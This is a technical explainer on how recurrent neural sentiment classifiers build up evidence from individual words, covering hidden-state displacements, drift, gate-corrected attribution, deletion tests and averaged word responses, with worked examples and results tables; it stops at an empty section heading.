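# How recurrent sentiment networks accumulate evidence from individual words

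## How a recurrent network reads a review

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. In its simplest form, a program takes in a whole review and returns one of two labels. Gosai, De and colleagues (2026), in *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*, trace the machine-learning version of the task to a 2002 collection of 2,000 film reviews, on which classifiers that used only which words occurred reached about 82% accuracy.

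A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a text one word at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers from each word to the next. RNNs, together with attention mechanisms, raised accuracy on the standard film-review tests to 90–93%. Transformers and large language models, which score 94–98%, have since replaced them in practice. Small RNNs remain useful to researchers, who can analyse a trained one as a dynamical system and also use them as models of the brain's prefrontal cortex. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) surveys both lines of work.

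### From words to a verdict

The first step turns words into numbers. The program has a fixed vocabulary and stores a vector, the word's embedding, for each entry. Training adjusts the embeddings along with all the other weights. The networks that Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, trained on natural text had a vocabulary of 32,768 entries and embeddings of 128 numbers each. (Their software can split a rare word into pieces, so the units are strictly "tokens", but "word" is close enough for most purposes.)

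The network then applies one rule over and over:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the $t$-th word, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state before the network reads that word, and $h_t$ is the hidden state afterwards. In Aitken and colleagues' simpler networks, the hidden state is a vector of 256 numbers. The function $F$ has the same weights at every position, so if "delicious" has a different effect as the fifth word of a review than as the hundredth, the difference must come from the hidden state produced by the earlier words.

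After the last word, number $T$, the network computes a score, the logit:

$$\text{logit} = w \cdot h_T + b$$

The readout vector $w$ holds one learned weight per hidden unit, and $b$ is a learned constant. The dot product multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The network classifies the review as positive if the logit is above zero and negative if it is below zero. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the logit to a probability, so a logit of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the review is positive. For a task with more than two classes, the network has one readout vector and one logit per class. A researcher can also apply the readout earlier, such as after the tenth word, to find how the network would classify the review if it ended there.

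Geometrically, $w \cdot h$ is the length of $w$ times the projection of $h$ onto $w$, which is how far $h$ extends in the direction of $w$. The logit is this product plus the constant $b$. It therefore changes only when the hidden state moves along $w$, though movement at right angles to $w$ may still alter how the network processes the next word.

Training adjusts the network's weights so that its predicted probabilities fit the labels of whole reviews. In the basic set-up, individual words have no labels, so the network learns about "delicious" only from the labels of the reviews that contain it.

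### What a gate does

The oldest and simplest choice of $F$ is the "vanilla" RNN:

$$h_t = \tanh(W^{h} h_{t-1} + W^{x} x_t + b^{h})$$

The matrix $W^{h}$ mixes the old state, $W^{x}$ brings in the new word, and tanh squashes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The network recomputes its entire state at each word, so to hold a number steady over a 175-word review, it has to reproduce that number 175 times through the same matrix and tanh. Weights that do this are hard to find by training.

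Gated networks make holding on to a value easy. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each word, that multiplies another vector entry by entry and so lets some of it through. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two. In the notation of Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, with $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication and leaving out an extra tuning constant, the update is:

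$$r_t = \sigma(W^{rh} h_{t-1} + W^{rx} x_t + b^{r})$$
$$u_t = \sigma(W^{uh} h_{t-1} + W^{ux} x_t + b^{u})$$
$$c_t = \tanh(W^{ch}(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W^{cx} x_t + b^{c})$$
$$h_t = u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) \odot c_t$$

The vector $c_t$ is a candidate for the new state. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate, and the update gate $u_t$ sets how much of its old value each unit keeps as it moves toward the candidate. Suppose a unit is at 0.6 and its candidate is −0.4. The unit moves to 0.5 if its update gate is 0.9, and to −0.3 if the gate is 0.1. A network can therefore keep its state almost unchanged when it reads "the" or "table" and change it much more when it reads "horrible". Some papers, including *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015), write the last line the other way round, so that a gate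 near 1 means replacement.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is older than the GRU and carries two vectors. The first, the cell state, is its memory. A forget gate scales down the old contents of the cell state, an input gate scales the new material, and the network adds the two. An output gate then controls how much of the cell state passes into the second vector, which the readout uses. Because separate gates control keeping and adding, a cell can keep its full contents while adding to them, as a running total requires. Karpathy and colleagues measured the gates in LSTMs trained to predict the next character of a text and found several cells whose forget gates stayed almost fully open nearly all the time. They described these cells as "nearly perfect integrators".

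Collins and colleagues instead simplified the GRU. Their update-gate RNN (UGRNN) drops the reset gate and keeps only the choice between the old value and the candidate. They also compared the architectures after very extensive tuning and found only small differences in capacity. Every design stored roughly five bits of information about its task per weight, and about one number from its input history per hidden unit. The vanilla network had slightly more capacity than the gated ones but was far harder to train. This suggests that gates mainly help training find a good solution, and that networks with different architectures might well find similar ones.

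### Word counting as the standard of comparison

The rival that any recurrent network has to beat is the bag-of-words model. It gives each word $v$ in the vocabulary one fixed weight $\beta_v$, counts how often the word occurs in the review ($n_v$), and computes:

$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_v \beta_v n_v$$

A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it gives "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, explained that this method still works well on long documents because a few strong words, such as "awesome" or "exhilarating", are enough to identify the sentiment. They noted that accuracy on single sentences had stayed at about 80% for years.

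A recurrent network would be equivalent to a bag-of-words model if each word added its own fixed vector to the hidden state, regardless of the current state. The final state would be the starting state plus the sum of those vectors, and the logit would be a sum of one number per word. A real network departs from word counting exactly to the extent that a word's effect depends on the state in which it arrives, or fades afterwards. The bag-of-words weights also provide an outside measure of valence, which is how positive or negative a word is as evidence. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used the sign and size of those weights to sort words into positive, negative and neutral before examining what the words did inside a network.

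Three collections of reviews recur in this research:

- **Yelp** holds reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built a two-class version with 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews, in which one and two stars count as negative and higher ratings as positive. They also built a five-class version, with 650,000 training and 50,000 test reviews, that keeps the star ratings. Maheswaranathan and colleagues give an average length of about 175 words; Aitken and colleagues give 143 for the five-star version.
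- **IMDB** holds 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. Stanford, which hosts the set, calls them "highly polar", so lukewarm opinions are scarce. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, put the reviews at roughly ten times the length of those in the short-review collections.
- **The Stanford Sentiment Treebank** holds 11,855 single sentences from film reviews. Three people judged each of the 215,154 phrases inside those sentences, so this set, unusually, has labels below the level of the whole text. Socher and colleagues made it to test how models handle combinations of words such as negation.

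Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four architectures on all three and reported these test accuracies for the best network of each type:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 93.4% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Vanilla RNN | 93.0% | 87.1% | 78.1% |
| UGRNN | 95.7% | 88.0% | 77.7% |
| GRU | 95.8% | 86.9% | 80.3% |
| LSTM | 95.1% | 86.9% | 80.1% |

Word counting beats the vanilla network on every dataset and beats all four networks on IMDB. The gated networks have a clear lead only on Yelp, of about two percentage points, which is probably why the most detailed analyses use Yelp. Even there, most of the benefit of word order may come from short phrases. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier counting single words had a 7.76% error rate on two-class Yelp. Counting phrases of up to five words lowered it to 4.36%, below the 5.26% of their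 own LSTM. A model that adds up words can therefore reach most of the networks' accuracy, which leaves a few percentage points at most for a theory of the networks to explain in some other way.

### Single units and the whole state

Researchers first tried to interpret recurrent networks by examining one hidden unit at a time. Karpathy and colleagues coloured the characters of *War and Peace* and the Linux source code by the value of a single LSTM cell, and some cells were easy to interpret. One started high on each new line and declined until the line ended. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although errors were propagated back over only 100 characters during training. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool for this kind of inspection. The user marks a stretch of text, and the tool identifies the units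 that are active throughout it and finds other passages where the same units are active together. Strobelt and colleagues wrote that earlier studies of hidden states had found interpretable patterns "but also significant noise".

The best-known single unit tracks the sentiment of the text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found it in an LSTM variant with 4,096 units that they had trained to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. A threshold on the unit's final value classified IMDB reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, the reviews largely had the matching sentiment. They concluded that this unit held nearly all of the network's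 information about sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest tested the conclusion by deleting the unit. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on the IMDB set and rose slightly on the Stanford sentences, from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these did better on the Stanford sentences than the sentiment unit alone. The unit is an excellent indicator of sentiment, but the same information is also spread over many other units, so studying that unit alone would give a wrong idea of where the network stores this information.

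We would expect a classifier to spread a running total across its units, because the logit is a sum over all of them and training depends on that sum. Each of the 256 units can hold a small share of the total, mixed with other information. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted every unit of an LSTM over the first 150 words of a positive and a negative review, and the tangled lines showed no obvious difference between the two. They therefore treated the hidden state as a single point in a space with one dimension per unit, and followed how that point moves.

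Nobody can picture 256 dimensions, so researchers use principal components analysis (PCA). PCA treats the hidden states a network passes through while reading many reviews as a cloud of points, and finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction, or component, is a weighted mixture of all the units and accounts for a known share of the total variance. If the first two components account for most of the variance, a flat plot shows most of how the hidden states differ.

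Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the top two or three principal components of the Yelp LSTM's hidden states captured about 90% of the variance across 1,000 test reviews. The states of untrained networks reading the same reviews spread over many more directions. However, PCA ranks directions by how much the state varies along them, not by how much they matter. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) later found that the response to words like "not" lies in directions that the top two components miss.

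In a two-dimensional plot, the network's hidden state traces a path as it reads a review. The path starts near the middle and drifts towards one end for a positive review and the other end for a negative one. Words like "amazing" move the state towards the positive end, words like "horrible" move it towards the negative end, and most words hardly move it. A researcher can measure the displacement, which is the change in the hidden state when the network reads one word, for every word in every review.

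## Measuring how far one word moves the hidden state

In symbols, the displacement at word number $t$ is:

$$\Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

The change a word makes to the hidden state has one number per hidden unit, so it has a direction as well as a size. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) calls this change the model's "response" to the word, and Aitken and colleagues call it a "deflection". The meaning of $\Delta h$ also varies between papers. In one equation, Aitken and colleagues use it for the distance between the hidden state and a fixed point, a state that the network leaves unchanged when the input is zero.

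Computing the displacement takes only one pass through the review, which produces all the states. However, the displacement includes changes that the word did not cause. A network that gradually forgets will lose some of its stored total while reading "the", and the displacement for "the" will include that loss. Two other measures are meant to isolate the effect of the word itself. Below, "raw difference" means $h_t - h_{t-1}$, as distinct from these two measures.

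### Drift and the effect of the word

Suppose the network received a vector of zeros in place of the word's embedding. It would still apply its update rule, and its state would move from $h_{t-1}$ to $F(h_{t-1}, 0)$. The word accounts only for the gap between that state and the one the network actually reached. Adding and subtracting $F(h_{t-1}, 0)$ splits the raw difference into two parts:

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = \underbrace{F(h_{t-1}, 0) - h_{t-1}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{F(h_{t-1}, x_t) - F(h_{t-1}, 0)}_{\text{word-driven displacement}}$$

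The drift depends only on the old state, so it is the same whichever word comes next. When the old state is a fixed point, the drift is zero and the raw difference equals the word-driven displacement. The further the old state is from a fixed point, the more the two measures can differ.

A vector of zeros is one possible stand-in for "no word", and a different choice would move some of the change from one part to the other. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their analysis with the average embedding of all the words in the vocabulary, and their results did not change. The average embedding was less than 0.008 away from the zero vector, so in their networks a zero input is close to an average word. Other networks may have embeddings that are not centred on zero, so the check is worth repeating for each one.

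The third measure is a linear estimate of the word-driven displacement:

$$F(h_{t-1}, x_t) - F(h_{t-1}, 0) \approx J^{\text{inp}} x_t \qquad \text{where} \qquad J^{\text{inp}}_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The matrix $J^{\text{inp}}$ is the input Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which unit $i$ of the new state changes as entry $j$ of the input moves away from zero, with the old state held at $h_{t-1}$.

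For a single unit of a vanilla RNN, the linear estimate is good when a word's input is small. The unit adds up its inputs and applies tanh to the total. If the old state and the constant contribute a total of 0, a word that adds 0.2 moves the unit to 0.197, close to the linear estimate of 0.2. A word that adds 2 moves the unit to 0.964, far below the estimate of 2. If the old state had already brought the total to 2, the word that adds 0.2 would move the unit by only 0.012, against an estimate of 0.014. The same word can therefore have an effect about 17 times smaller when the unit is already near its limit.

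The linear estimate is useful because one matrix covers the whole vocabulary. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo encode each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's position, so each column of the input Jacobian is the estimated displacement for one word. Multiplying the matrix by the readout vector gives one number for each of the 90,000 words in their vocabulary, and they treat these numbers as the counterpart of the weights in a bag-of-words model.

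They tested the estimate in a GRU trained on a toy language in which a handful of words have fixed integer values. Along the readout, a word's estimated effect averaged about 92% of its full effect, though the estimate may have been less accurate for individual words, since errors can cancel out in an average ratio. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran a stricter test on their Yelp LSTM. They replaced the whole update with a linear one, centred on the nearest fixed point, and the predicted next state was off by about 10% of the length of the true state. If a word moves the state by a tenth of the state's length, this error is as large as the movement. The errors also built up when they ran the linear version for many words. The linear estimate is best suited to single steps and comparisons between words.

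### Dividing the logit among the words

Raw differences have one property that makes them attractive despite the drift. If we add them up over a whole review, every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (h_t - h_{t-1}) = h_T - h_0$$

Taking the dot product with the readout vector divides the logit among the words:

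$$\text{logit} = (w \cdot h_0 + b) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

The term in brackets is the logit before the first word is processed. Each remaining term is the change in the logit at one word, and it can serve as that word's contribution to the final logit. The sum is exact for any list of vectors, including the states of an untrained network, so its exactness is no evidence that the contributions are sensible.

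A network with a single hidden unit shows what can go wrong. Let its rule be

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

so that it keeps 90% of its total at each word and then adds the value of the new word. It starts at zero and reads "good" (+1), "the" (0) and "bad" (−0.5). Its state goes to 1, then to 0.9, and then to 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

| Word | State afterwards | Raw difference | Drift | Word-driven displacement | Share after forgetting |
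|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | 0.31 | −0.59 | −0.09 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | | **0.31** | **−0.19** | **0.5** | **0.31** |

The raw differences make "the" look like a mildly negative word, although its value is zero, and they make "bad" look worse than it is. "Good" keeps its full +1 even though the network has forgotten 19% of it by the end. All the forgetting counts against the words that happen to come later. The word-driven displacements recover the true values of the three words, but they add up to 0.5, which is not the final state. (The linear estimate gives the same values here, because the rule is already linear in $x_t$.)

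The last column solves both problems by multiplying each word-driven displacement by 0.9 for every word that follows. "Good" has two words after it, so its share is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The shares add up to the final state, and the share for "the" is zero.

The error in the raw differences grows with the length of the text. If ten neutral words follow "good", the state falls from 1 to 0.35, so the raw differences for those words add up to −0.65 even though the words have no value. After "bad", the same words would get positive scores, so a neutral word's raw difference tends to have the opposite sign to the sentiment that came before it.

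This matters less when the network's total fades slowly. If the network kept 99.9% of its total at each word, the raw differences would be +1, −0.001 and −0.501, almost the same as the corrected shares. The slowest-fading part of the state in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' Yelp LSTM fades at about this rate, but most other parts fade much faster. We therefore expect raw differences to be fairly reliable for the running total of sentiment and much less reliable for the rest of the hidden state.

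### Correcting for forgetting in a gated network

A real network has no single rate of forgetting. Its gates set a new rate for every unit at every word. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, extend the correction to this case. They write $\alpha_t$ for the vector of fractions that the network keeps of its old state when it reads word $t$. The new material that enters at that word is whatever the kept part does not account for:

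$$q_t = h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

Each later word leaves only a fraction of this material in place. If the network starts from $h_0 = 0$, its final state is the sum of what survives:

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_T \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot q_t$$ In a GRU, $\alpha_t$ is simply the update gate, so one ordinary pass through the text provides everything the formula needs. The readout vector then turns each term into a share of the logit, as before.

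Like the previous equation, this one is exact because the intermediate terms cancel, so it holds for any values of $\alpha$. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives back the raw differences, and setting every $\alpha$ to 0 assigns the entire final state to the last word. The justification for using the gates as $\alpha$ must therefore come from how the network works. In a GRU that justification is good but incomplete, because the new material is $(1-u_t) \odot c_t$, and the candidate $c_t$ depends partly on the old state. If a network preserves its total by copying it through the candidate, the formula will credit old evidence to new words. A vanilla RNN rebuilds its whole state this way at every step and has no gate to use as $\alpha$.

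Du and colleagues tested raw differences against their corrected scores on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and on Yelp reviews of up to 40 words. They picked 78 Stanford texts and 99 Yelp reviews that each contained both a clearly positive and a clearly negative adjective, and counted how often the positive adjective got the higher score. Chance would give 50%. They used a GRU, an LSTM and a bidirectional GRU, which combines one GRU reading forwards with another reading backwards.

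| Dataset | Network | Raw difference | Corrected for gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | GRU | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Stanford | LSTM | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| Stanford | Bidirectional GRU | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| Yelp | GRU | 55.6% | 87.9% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Yelp | Bidirectional GRU | 86.9% | 92.9% |

For the Yelp GRU, the raw differences did little better than chance, and the correction fixed most of the errors. In the other cases the gains were small, and in one the correction made the results worse. There were so few texts that several of these gaps come from only a handful of them. For example, the corrected score's lead on the Stanford LSTM comes from two texts.

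This test checks agreement with lists of positive and negative words, so a faithful score could fail it if the network itself had learned the wrong sentiment for a word. Du and colleagues also tested the scores against the network's behaviour. They took 142 Stanford texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher score, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Choosing the part by raw differences gave an average fall of 0.21 in both the GRU and the LSTM, while choosing it by the corrected scores gave 0.31 in the GRU and 0.32 in the LSTM. They argue that the raw differences overrate the first part because they ignore what the network forgets while reading the second. The one-unit example would lead us to expect this fault.

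### Which state to use in an LSTM

A GRU has a single state vector, but an LSTM has two. Write $m_t$ for its cell state, $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ for its forget, input and output gates, and $g_t$ for the new material:

$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

The output gate can change $h$ even when the memory stays the same. Suppose $\tanh(m_t)$ stays at 0.8 in some unit while the output gate drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The value of $h$ then falls from 0.72 to 0.24. If the gate returns to 0.9 at the next word, $h$ returns to 0.72. The raw differences in $h$ would give the first word a large negative score and the second an equally large positive one.

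Ming and colleagues measure displacements in an LSTM's cell state $m$ because it holds the long-term memory. But the readout vector applies to the hidden state $h$, so a displacement in $m$ does not translate directly into a change in the logit. Du and colleagues work with $h$ instead. They approximate the fraction of $h_{t-1}$ kept as $f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$ by treating $m_t$ as roughly $h_t / o_t$. This ratio can exceed 1 when the output gate opens, which makes it hard to interpret as a fraction. Calculating drift requires carrying both $h$ and $m$ forward, since the LSTM needs both to compute its next state.

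Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, found a way to measure changes in the cell state and still divide up the logit. The last output gate, $o_T$, is the only one that affects the verdict directly, so they apply it to every word. Their cell-difference score for word $t$ and class $k$ is

$$\exp\big(w_k \cdot [\,o_T \odot (\tanh m_t - \tanh m_{t-1})\,]\big)$$

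where $w_k$ is the readout vector for the class. Multiplying the scores of all the words gives $\exp(w_k \cdot h_T)$, which is the quantity the network converts into a probability. A score of 1 means that the word had no effect on the class, and a score of 2 means that it doubled this quantity. The logarithm of the score is an additive share of the logit.

The cell-difference score has the same fault as the raw difference, because it ignores what the forget gates do later. Murdoch and Szlam correct it by replacing each cell state with the part of it that survives to the end of the text:

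$$\tilde m_t = \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big) \odot m_t$$

The corrected score is the same expression with $\tilde m_t$ and $\tilde m_{t-1}$ in place of $m_t$ and $m_{t-1}$. The corrected scores still multiply to $\exp(w_k \cdot h_T)$.

The tanh makes a word's share depend on word order. Suppose that two words each add 1 to a cell and that the network forgets nothing. The first word's share is tanh(1) = 0.76, and the second word's is tanh(2) − tanh(1) = 0.20. The first share is almost four times as large, even though both words add the same amount to the cell. Averaging over both possible orders would give each word 0.48. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) uses this kind of averaging in a later method called contextual decomposition, which can also score the interaction between words.

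### Testing the scores by turning them into rules

Murdoch and Szlam tested whether their scores captured what the LSTM had learned by using them to build a much simpler classifier. Its rules are phrases of one to five words. They score a phrase for the positive and negative classes separately, multiplying the scores of its words at each occurrence and averaging the products over all occurrences. The ratio of the two averages shows which class the phrase supports and how strongly. Scoring every possible phrase would take too long, so they consider only phrases in which every word scores above 1.1 for some class.

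The classifier searches a review for each phrase in turn, from strongest to weakest, and returns the class of the first one it finds. The strongest Yelp phrases included "hidden gem" and "worst customer service ever".

For comparison, Murdoch and Szlam extracted rules from gradient scores as well, which measure how sensitive the training loss is to small changes in a word's embedding. They also applied the method to WikiMovies, a set of questions about films in which an LSTM has to pick the answer out of Wikipedia articles. The test accuracies were:

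| Classifier | Yelp | Stanford | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM itself | 95.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| Rules from corrected scores | 86.5% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Rules from cell-difference scores | 81.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Rules from gradient scores | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.4% |

In Murdoch and Szlam's results, the corrected score is 1.2 percentage points behind the cell-difference score on the Stanford sentences and 5.3 points ahead on Yelp, although they wrote that it "equals or outperforms" the cell-difference score on the sentiment tasks. The Stanford test set has 1,821 sentences, so the gap there is about 22 sentences and could easily be chance. The Yelp test set is much larger, and the lead there is far too big to be chance. This pattern makes sense if forgetting is the problem, because Yelp reviews average 160 words and the Stanford texts have at most 52, which gives the network much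 less time to forget. On WikiMovies the corrected score does better overall, with its largest lead on questions about a film's genre (65% against 42%), but slightly worse on two of the thirteen types of question.

The rules are a coarse test, however. Even the best of them are much less accurate than word counting, which reaches about 93% on Yelp, and Murdoch and Szlam's table includes a bag-of-words result of 82.6% on the Stanford sentences. Because one phrase decides each review, the test mainly shows whether the highest scores belong to the right phrases, and shows little about the many small scores that also go into a running total.

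The rules misclassify some reviews because a phrase's average score cannot account for how the rest of the sentence changes the phrase's meaning. They labeled one review negative because it contained the word "mess", but the full phrase was "a big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". They labeled another positive because it contained "gets the job done", but the sentence went on to describe the film as a sleepy afternoon rental. The LSTM classified both reviews correctly.

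Murdoch and Szlam also compared the scores word by word on a WikiMovies article, using a question about who starred in the film *West is West*. The corrected scores highlighted "it stars" and the actor's name, and were 1 for the vast majority of the other words. The cell-difference scores varied widely from word to word and were hard to interpret.

### Networks in which each contribution is exact

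Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, described Murdoch and Szlam's division of the output as "exact, but not unique". They took a different approach and designed a network that needs no approximation or choice of gates. It has a separate matrix and a separate vector for every possible input:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

The input selects which matrix and vector to use, and the update contains no tanh or other nonlinear function. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the final state as a sum with one term per input:

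$$h_T = W_{x_T} \cdots W_{x_1} h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_{x_T} \cdots W_{x_{t+1}}\, b_{x_t}$$

Each input contributes its own vector, which the matrices of all later inputs transform. The contribution does not depend on earlier inputs. This is the important difference from a GRU or LSTM, where the same word has different effects in different states. The one-unit example above is a network of this type in which every word has the "matrix" 0.9, and the shares after forgetting are the words' exact contributions.

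Foerster and colleagues trained their network to predict the next character in Wikipedia text, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. In one example, the network reads "annual reve". From "reve" alone, it would predict "r", as in "reverse". Adding the contributions from "annual" changes the prediction to "n", as in "revenue". The researchers could calculate exactly how much each earlier character added to the score of each possible next character.

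With about 1.3 million weights, the network scored 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), against 1.59 for a GRU or LSTM of the same size. An ordinary linear network, which uses one matrix for all inputs, scored 3.1 bits, so switching matrices gives most of the improvement that nonlinear functions give in other networks. With 80,000 weights, the network scored 1.92 bits, against 1.83 for the GRU. The LSTM also did better at equal size when the inputs were pairs of characters, of which there are 729, instead of single characters.

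The problem is much worse with words, because a vocabulary of 32,768 words and a hidden state of 256 numbers would require about 2.1 billion weights for the matrices alone. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged that very large vocabularies would need a further mechanism. They did not study a sentiment task, so their network serves here only as a standard for what an exact answer looks like.

Even when the formula is exact, a word whose contribution is zero can matter. Suppose the word "but" has a zero vector and a matrix that halves everything before it. Its own contribution is then zero, although it changes the verdict more than most words in the review. Its effect appears in the formula as smaller contributions from the earlier words, which is a reasonable convention for a word that only weakens other words.

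### Deleting a word and running the network again

The measures so far all use the network's internal values. A simpler method is to delete the word, run the network again, and compare the outputs. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this for three networks trained on the Stanford sentences. They scored a word's importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is deleted, averaged over the test examples that contain it. "Wonderful" scored 0.7 in a vanilla RNN, 3.3 in an LSTM and 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM.

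Li and colleagues concluded that LSTMs are more sensitive to sentiment words, presumably because of their gates, but the relative measure exaggerates such differences. A deletion that lowers the probability of the correct label from 99% to 90% scores about 9.5, while a much larger fall, from 60% to 30%, scores only 1.4. A network that starts out more confident therefore tends to get higher scores for the same words.

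The method is good at finding mistakes. Deleting "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" made the bidirectional LSTM much more confident in the correct, positive label. The network had evidently treated "skip" as a criticism of the film.

If we replace a word's embedding with zeros but keep its position, the state at that position changes by exactly the word-driven displacement. Running the network to the end shows how much of that change survives the later words. In the one-unit example, replacing "good" with zeros lowers the final state by 0.81, the part of its contribution that remains after forgetting. Removing a word entirely also removes one step of forgetting. If we cut "the" from the example, the final state rises from 0.31 to 0.4.

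Unlike the raw differences, the effects of deleting each word separately need not add up to the logit in a nonlinear network. Measuring them also takes one extra run per word, or about 175 for an average Yelp review. In addition, a text with a missing word may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Du and colleagues found that deleting irrelevant words sometimes caused a large drop in probability by making the sentence ungrammatical, so they restricted their deletion test to whole sentences.

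Murdoch and colleagues measured how well deletion scores and corrected LSTM scores correlated with the weights of a bag-of-words model. On the Stanford sentences, the correlation was 0.51 for deletion and 0.49 for the corrected score. On short Yelp reviews, it was 0.36 for deletion and 0.56 for the corrected score, the highest of the five methods they tried.

Their other task used Stanford reviews in which one third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how clearly each method scored positive passages above negative ones, on a scale from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation. Deletion got 0.58. The corrected score got 0 and tended to rate the negative passages as more positive than the positive ones. Murdoch and colleagues attributed the problem to the older methods mixing information about the whole document into the scores of individual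 words and phrases. This makes sense for the corrected score, because the gates and the new material at each word both depend on the state that the earlier words have produced.

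## Averaging a word's displacements over many texts

Each time a network reads "good", it produces a slightly different displacement. The embedding of "good" is always the same, so all the differences come from the hidden state left by the earlier words. That state affects the gates, how close each unit is to its limit, and how much the network forgets at this step. If the previous word was "not", the displacement may point the other way. A single displacement is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned about a word, and the obvious remedy is to average over many occurrences.

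### The expected response

Ming and colleagues treat words and hidden states as random variables. They define the expected response to a word with embedding $x$ as

$$s(x) = E(\Delta h_t \mid x) = E\big(E(\Delta h_t \mid x, h_{t-1})\big)$$

where $E(\cdot \mid x)$ is the average over all the occasions on which the network reads that word. The second form takes the average in two stages: first with the previous state fixed, and then over the previous states that occur before this word. Once both the word and the previous state are fixed, the displacement has only one possible value, so the first stage is trivial and the formula becomes

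$$s(x) = \sum_{h} p(h \mid x)\,\big[F(h, x) - h\big]$$

Here $p(h \mid x)$ is how often the network is in state $h$ when the word arrives. These frequencies come from the texts, so the expected response depends on the corpus as well as the network. An average over one-star reviews can differ from an average over five-star reviews even with the same network weights.

The estimator is the ordinary mean over the word's $n_x$ occurrences:

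$$\hat s(x) = \frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t\,:\,x_t = x} \Delta h_t$$

In practice, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network over every text in a corpus, starting each text from the network's usual initial state.
2. At each word, subtract the previous hidden state from the new one and record the result with the word.
3. Group the recorded displacements by word.
4. For each word, compute the mean and the spread of the displacements in every hidden unit.

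A thousand Yelp reviews of 175 words each give 175,000 displacements, or about 45 million numbers for a network with 256 units. A program can avoid storing them all by keeping a count, a sum and a sum of squares for each word, which are enough to compute means and standard deviations but not percentiles. A word's average effect on the logit is the dot product of its mean displacement with the readout vector.

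The earlier "top K contexts" method in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) also records the hidden state at every word of a corpus. Instead of averaging, it lists the short passages at which a given unit reaches its highest values. One unit's list included "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing". Such a list doesn't show a word's usual effect, as the expected response does.

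### Grouping words and units in RNNVis

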